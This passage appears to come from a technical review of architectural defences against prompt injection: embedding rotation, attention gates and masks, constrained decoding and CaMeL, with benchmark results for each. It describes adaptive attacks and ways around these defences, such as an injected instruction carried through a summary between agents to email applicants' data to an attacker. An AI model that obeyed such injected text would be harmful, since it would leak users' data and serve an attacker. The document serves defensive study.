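Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on ordinary instructions and then injected text that tried to make it write the word "hacked". The model resisted 51% of the attacks on average with reserved delimiters alone and 66% with role vectors. Against the most effective attack, which adds a fake reply and then a new instruction, role vectors raised resistance from 7% to 40%. When the training data also included attacks, both versions resisted more than 99% of similar attacks, and role vectors raised resistance to less familiar ones from 83% to 90%. The researchers acknowledge that the method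 has limited robustness to adaptive attacks.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a fixed operation instead of a learned vector. They split the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and rotate every pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

The pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), a vector of the same length at a right angle to the original. The word "delete" on a web page therefore enters the network as a different vector from the word "delete" in an instruction. The code fully determines the rotation, but the network still has to learn what rotated text means. The same rotation would work equally well in a network trained to obey data and ignore instructions.

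The researchers trained six models on about 52,000 ordinary tasks that contained no attacks. They then placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt, and scored how well each model followed it in the instruction part and ignored it in the data part. Rotation raised this separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points compared with models that used reserved markers. The average success rate of injections across the models fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test and from 45% to 36% on another. When they gave the injected text unrotated embeddings, one model followed it almost twice as often, so the rotation does affect behaviour.

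Linear probes could tell instructions from data perfectly at the input of the rotated model, and at later layers they remained more accurate than in the other models. In the model with learned role vectors, the probes also started at 100% accuracy but fell at later layers to roughly the level of an ordinary model. Marking the role on every token keeps it from fading over a long text, but it may still fade as the text passes through the network's layers.

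Zverev and colleagues also found much less benefit from learned role vectors than Wu and colleagues did. On Llama-2-13B, which both groups tested with similar attacks, the average attack success rate was 45.3% with markers and 44.2% with role vectors. One possible reason is that Zverev and colleagues also gave the ordinary model a written explanation of which text was data, making it a stronger baseline.

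#### Rotation in an agent

All of these tests involved a single exchange without tools. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) added the rotation to gpt-oss-20b and also tested it as an agent. On the separation test, the modified model followed 8.7% of the instructions placed in data, down from 71.3%, and still carried out 89.6% of the legitimate ones. But on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks that require tools, it completed only 9 of 95 tasks even when there was no attack. The original model completed 60.

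In 79 of the 95 tasks, the model never received a tool result. In one, it said it was fetching a to-do list and then stopped. Only outside text was rotated, so the model had usually failed before seeing any rotated text, and the damage must be in the retrained weights. The rotation probably caused it, because when a small set of added weights was fine-tuned on the same kind of data, the model solved 64% of tasks without rotation and 8% with it.

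Shilov and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but they made a serious attempt to get it working, trying eight versions with different data, training methods and choices of which text to rotate. None completed more than 11% of the tasks. Training the rotation on multi-step tool use from the beginning might work better.

### Learned limits on attention

The next designs change attention directly. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, combine role vectors with a table of biases:

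new score = old score + B(source of the reading token, source of the token it reads)

The four sources are the operator, the model itself, the user together with other trusted data, and untrusted data. This gives a table of 16 numbers, which every attention head in every layer shares. Before the final stage of training, the researchers set two of them to large negative values, so that neither the model's own text nor user text draws much on untrusted data. The entry for user text matters because a user message that follows a web page could absorb the page's content, and the reply could then draw on that content through the user message.

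Zhang and colleagues call the result an "architectural level defense guarantee", but a large negative bias only reduces attention to untrusted tokens, whereas a bias of minus infinity would block it. A bias of −10 multiplies an untrusted token's weight before normalization by 0.000045, and raising the token's score by 10 cancels the bias. Even with equal scores, about 22,000 untrusted tokens would together draw as much attention as one trusted token. The researchers don't publish the bias values they used, so readers can't tell how large a score an attacker would need. Training can also change all 16 values, so the code fixes only where the biases apply.

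In tests on Llama-3-8B, injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time on four datasets. Two attacks that used the model's weights to optimize their wording succeeded 1.4% and 1.6% of the time, down from about 50% on the undefended model. When the researchers set the biases to zero after training, ordinary injections succeeded 68 to 90% of the time, compared with 17 to 33% on the undefended model. The trained network evidently depended on the biases and had little resistance to injections without them.

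These results depend on unusually precise labels. In the attack examples used for training, the researchers labelled only the injected sentence as untrusted and the document around it as trusted. An application that knew exactly where the injection was could delete it. In practice, it would have to label the whole document as untrusted, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model would then suppress legitimate content just as strongly. Their main test of usefulness used general requests, on which the defended Llama did about as well as the original. This is little evidence of how well it could use an untrusted document.

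#### A separate gate for each head

*Heads of Security* avoids suppressing a document everywhere by letting each attention head learn its own limits:

new score = old score + log(gate)

A gate is a number between 0 and 1. Adding log(gate) to a token's attention score before softmax multiplies the token's unnormalized weight by the gate. Each head has separate gates for trusted text, untrusted text and the template's own tokens, and these depend on both the kind of token attending and the kind attended to. Trusted text includes the system message, the user's messages and everything the model writes. Tool results are normally untrusted.

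This adds 18,432 parameters to gpt-oss-20b and 46,080 to Llama-3.3-70B, and training changes only those parameters. Training can stop an attention head that picks out instructions from attending to web pages, while a head that looks up facts still attends to them.

Each gate is the output of a function that never reaches zero. The table shows the effect on a head that reads one trusted token and a number of untrusted ones, all with equal scores.

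| Untrusted tokens | Their attention without a gate | Their attention with a gate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 91% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% |

An attacker can also cancel a gate of 0.1 by raising a token's score by 2.3, which is well within the average spread of 5.7 that Veličković and colleagues measured in the smaller of two Gemma models. Defeating one gate is therefore easy in theory, but the model has well over a thousand heads, and the attacker has to find text that gets past enough of them at once.

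#### Adaptive attacks on the gates

Shilov and colleagues compared their gates with the latest version of SecAlign, which uses the same training examples but adjusts millions of ordinary weights. For the main test, they used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to write injections, with one attacker trained against each version of the target. They then tried every attacker on every version, with 100 goals not used in training. An attack succeeded if the target's first tool call was to the attacker's tool. The table gives the success rate of the best attacker.

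| Model | Undefended | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

A fixed set of injections succeeded 0% of the time against all three versions of gpt-oss-20b, including the undefended one. The gated version also resisted attacks better than GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer OpenAI model. The best attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna 36% of the time.

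A better attacker might exceed 10%. That figure came from the attacker trained against SecAlign, while the one trained against the gates themselves reached only 3%. Shilov and colleagues suggest that this second attacker succeeded too rarely during training to learn much. If so, part of the gates' advantage is that they make a first successful attack hard to find, and an attacker who starts with methods that worked elsewhere can get further.

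They also tested attackers who know the model's weights. An automated research process spent 50 rounds adapting an existing attack to the gates, and the resulting attack optimized a 120-token string for each case. The gates did not prevent the attack, but reaching a 50% success rate took about three times as much computation as it did against the undefended model or SecAlign.

The learned differences between heads matter. Shilov and colleagues also applied the same gate to untrusted text in every head of gpt-oss-20b. The table shows the results on AgentDojo under attack, with the weight of untrusted tokens relative to trusted ones before normalization.

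| Weight of untrusted tokens | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no gates) | 53.6% | 23.8% |
| 24% in every head | 60.8% | 11.1% |
| 9% in every head | 50.8% | 1.5% |
| 4% in every head | 22.6% | Below 0.4% |
| Learned for each head | 59.6% | 1.1% |

A uniform gate strong enough to block nearly all attacks also blocks most legitimate work. Learned gates balance security and usefulness much better, but only because training, rather than code, sets their values.

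#### What the gates cost

The gates change only the balance between kinds of text, so they have little effect on prompts that contain no untrusted text. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult exam questions, tested here with five solved examples in the prompt. On it, gpt-oss-20b scored 68% unmodified, 67% with gates, 59% with SecAlign and 52% with rotation. Llama-3.3-70B scored 56% unmodified, 55% with gates and 16% with SecAlign. The SecAlign version often answered one of the examples instead of the final question, much as models with some other defences failed to answer the second of two harmless questions. When the researchers put the examples in separate turns, its score rose to 54%.

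Results on agent tasks were less consistent. On AgentDojo without attacks, the gates raised Llama's completion rate from 53.7% to 58.5%. On AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, they lowered it from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7%. The gates reduced successful attacks on AgentDyn to 1.4%, compared with 5.4% for SecAlign, but losing almost half the completed tasks is a serious drawback. The gated gpt-oss-20b had no comparable loss under attack.

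The gates also made the model worse at reporting injections. On the email test from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, where the user wants a summary and a warning about anything suspicious, the share of injections that gpt-oss-20b flagged fell from 11.0% to 3.1%. A minority of heads had learned to draw more on untrusted text, and when the researchers left only those gates on, the model flagged 28.2%. It followed an injection in fewer than 1% of cases under every setting. A model with gates therefore seems able to use suspicious text without obeying it, but the training rewarded it only for not obeying.

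#### What role probes find

Shilov and colleagues repeated Ye and colleagues' role probes on gpt-oss-20b with and without gates. In the ordinary model, the probes often failed to label tool results as tool text. In the gated model, the probes labelled tool results much more accurately across the layers, and injected commands looked less like user text. This is the clearest sign so far that a model's recognition of roles can follow the labels when the architecture applies them to every token.

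The researchers trained new probes on the gated model, with tool passages labelled as untrusted, so the probes may partly detect the gates' direct effects on the activations. Those effects would still reflect the label rather than writing style, but detecting them would not show that the model's reply depends on them. Better role scores accompany lower attack rates, but no experiment yet shows that one causes the other.

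The model's own output also creates a gap that no gate setting closes, because everything the model writes counts as trusted. If its reasoning repeats an injected command, later tokens can read the copy without the restrictions on the original. The design of Zhang and colleagues has the same gap.

### Masks that set attention to zero

Like the causal mask, a mask based on trust gives every forbidden token an attention weight of exactly zero, regardless of the text or how the model is trained. But it blocks only the information flows its designer specifies, and the designer can easily choose the wrong ones.

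Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, proposes a mask called Contextual Integrity Verification. It ranks sources from highest to lowest as system text, user messages, tool results, documents and web pages, and signs each token's rank with a secret key so that any change can be detected. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. Gupta states a theorem that a lower-ranked token has no effect on the final activation of a higher-ranked one. The proof goes layer by layer, as it does for the causal mask.

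The rule as printed, however, points the other way:

new score = −∞ if the reading token ranks below the token it reads, and unchanged otherwise

This rule prevents tokens in a web page from attending to the system message but allows tokens in the system message to attend to a web page. It could help keep the system message secret, but it doesn't protect the message's authority. The theorem doesn't follow from it either, because the proof needs a mask that stops higher-ranked tokens from attending to lower-ranked ones.

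Correcting the direction, so that each token can read only text of its own rank or higher, also blocks indirect routes from lower-ranked to higher-ranked text. A web page could not influence a user message through a document, for example, because the document ranks above the web page and so cannot read it. Each step passes information only to text of the same or lower rank, so no series of steps can pass it to a higher rank. A mask that only stopped the reply from reading the web page would leave an indirect route, because a later user message could read the page and the reply could then read that message.

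In Gupta's design, no choice of rank lets the reply use a web page without also letting the page influence it. Each generated token inherits the lowest rank of the text before it, so a reply that follows a web page has the page's rank. Under the corrected mask, that reply can attend to everything, including an injected command, and the theorem doesn't protect it. Under the printed mask, it can't even attend to the user's question. Giving the reply the rank of user text would protect it under the corrected mask, but then it couldn't attend to the page at all.

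The corrected theorem does protect the system's and user's own text. The causal mask already protects this text from any web page that comes later, so the new mask adds protection only for messages that come after the page.

Gupta reports that none of 346 fixed attack prompts succeeded against the protected Llama-3-8B, while about half succeeded against the unprotected model. By the earlier formula, the true success rate for similar prompts could still be as high as about 0.9%, and the result provides little evidence about adaptive attacks. On ordinary tasks, 93.1% of the output tokens matched those of the unmodified model, and the time per reply roughly doubled, from 4.4 to 9.2 seconds. The design does not address conflicts between texts of equal rank.

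A simpler mask, described in Russinovich (2026), *What the Model Cannot See*, does achieve noninterference. It blocks every path out of a marked passage, so replacing the passage with another of the same length leaves every activation outside it bit-for-bit identical. Russinovich checked this on ten models with up to 120 billion parameters. The marker in this design has hard semantics and means "ignore this text", so the model can't use the text for anything. An ordinary model answered all eight questions about facts in such passages, and the masked model answered none.

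### Constraints on the output

Another option is to let the model read everything and restrict what it can write. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program works out at each step which tokens a formal grammar allows next. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest, as *GrammarRL* (2026) describes:

new probability of an allowed token = its old probability / total probability of all allowed tokens

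Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, "no" 0.1 and everything else 0.7. If the grammar allows only "yes" and "no", their probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33. No injection can produce a third answer, because the decoding loop applies the grammar just as it applies its list of stop tokens.

An application can choose the grammar based on what is in the model's context. For example, once a tool result has entered the conversation, the application can forbid the token that starts a tool call. The hand-built network in the previous section enforced the same rule through its weights, but a few lines of application code can enforce it for any model.

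The guarantee covers only the output's form. An injection can still change the answer from "no" to "yes" or, if the grammar allows any account number, direct a payment to the attacker's account. The guarantee also ensures only that each step can still lead to a valid output, so generation may stop before the output is complete. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) found that constrained models often produced invalid code because they reached a limit of 500 tokens before finishing. A decoder in *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) produced valid output in 100% of its tests but was moderately slower.

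Constraints can also lower the quality of the content, because a masking program checks only whether the output so far is valid. Suppose that, without masking, a model starts with "A" 90% of the time, but only 1% of those outputs turn out valid. It starts with "B" the other 10% of the time, and all of those outputs are valid. About 92% of its valid outputs therefore start with "B". Masking still lets the model start with "A" 90% of the time, then forces it into a continuation it would rarely have written. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and Van den Broeck, 2026) presents a correction that removes much of this bias at nearly the same speed.

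*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that constraining a short final answer generally improves it when the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, because the constraint removes invalid answers. Constraining the reasoning helps only under more specific conditions. For security, an application could therefore leave the reasoning free and constrain only the part that causes actions.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses ordinary code to control the actions as well as their form. It builds on Willison's proposal to divide the work between two language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes how it works.

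The first model, the planner, receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the data the tools return. It writes a short Python program. For "Send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack", the program would fetch the applicants' records, have them summarized, and send the result to Julie. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter stores this value in a variable, with a record of where it came from.

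Suppose an applicant's record contains an instruction to email everything to a stranger. The second model may try to follow it, but it has no way to send anything. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the injection can change only the value of a variable. The planner has already written the program, which contains no step that sends email.

#### What CaMeL guarantees

The first guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means that the choice and order of tool calls stay within a plan based only on trusted information. This holds whatever text the records contain, even if neither model recognizes an attack. The code therefore enforces the role even if the second model confuses every source it reads.

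Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan runs. For example, when a user asks the assistant to delete a calendar entry if they receive an email cancelling the meeting, anyone who can send a convincing email can cause the deletion. Untrusted data can also supply details of an action, such as a message's text or a bank account number.

The second guarantee addresses those details. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is Python code that checks where the arguments came from. One policy might block emails that would send private data to anyone without permission to read it. The check is exact, but someone has to write the right policy. For the invoice that the user wants paid, a policy could reject any account number taken from an email. That would block payment of both fraudulent and honest invoices unless the application had another way to confirm the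 number.

CaMeL also does not protect the wording of an answer. Shilov and colleagues point out that an injection can still bias a summary, because doing so requires no tool call. CaMeL does not guarantee that the planner understood the user correctly, either.

#### What CaMeL costs

The planner has to write the whole program before seeing any data, which is difficult when the next step depends on what a document contains. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of AgentDojo's tasks without a defence and 28.1% with CaMeL. CaMeL reduced the success rate of the more effective of two attacks from 50.4% to 0.3%. *ToolFence* (2026) also found that CaMeL was much slower than simple filters or added warnings.

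Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models and found that more capable models tended to lose less usefulness, and the strongest lost only a modest amount. This makes sense, since a model that programs better can anticipate more of what a plan will need.

#### How the guarantee fails between agents

The guarantee depends on correctly identifying which text is trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for the applicants' records, had them summarized, and told a third agent to send the summary to Julie. A malicious instruction from the database was still present in the summary.

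The first two agents handled the text as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planner treats every request as coming from its user. The planner therefore treated the injected instruction as the user's and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Each agent had followed its own rules, but the third agent never received the record of where the text came from.

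Peters-Gill and colleagues show that, under a mild assumption about what the agents can do, any system of this kind violates control-flow integrity as a whole if it has more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data. Their solution sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the record of each value's source as the value passes between agents, so the second planner never sees the data.

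On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately and 0.0% with the separate channels. The 0.2% understates the risk of protecting each agent separately, because the attack through the summary shows that someone who knows where the agents connect can get past that protection. The experiments used no policies on the arguments of tool calls, so they tested only whether attackers could change the plan.
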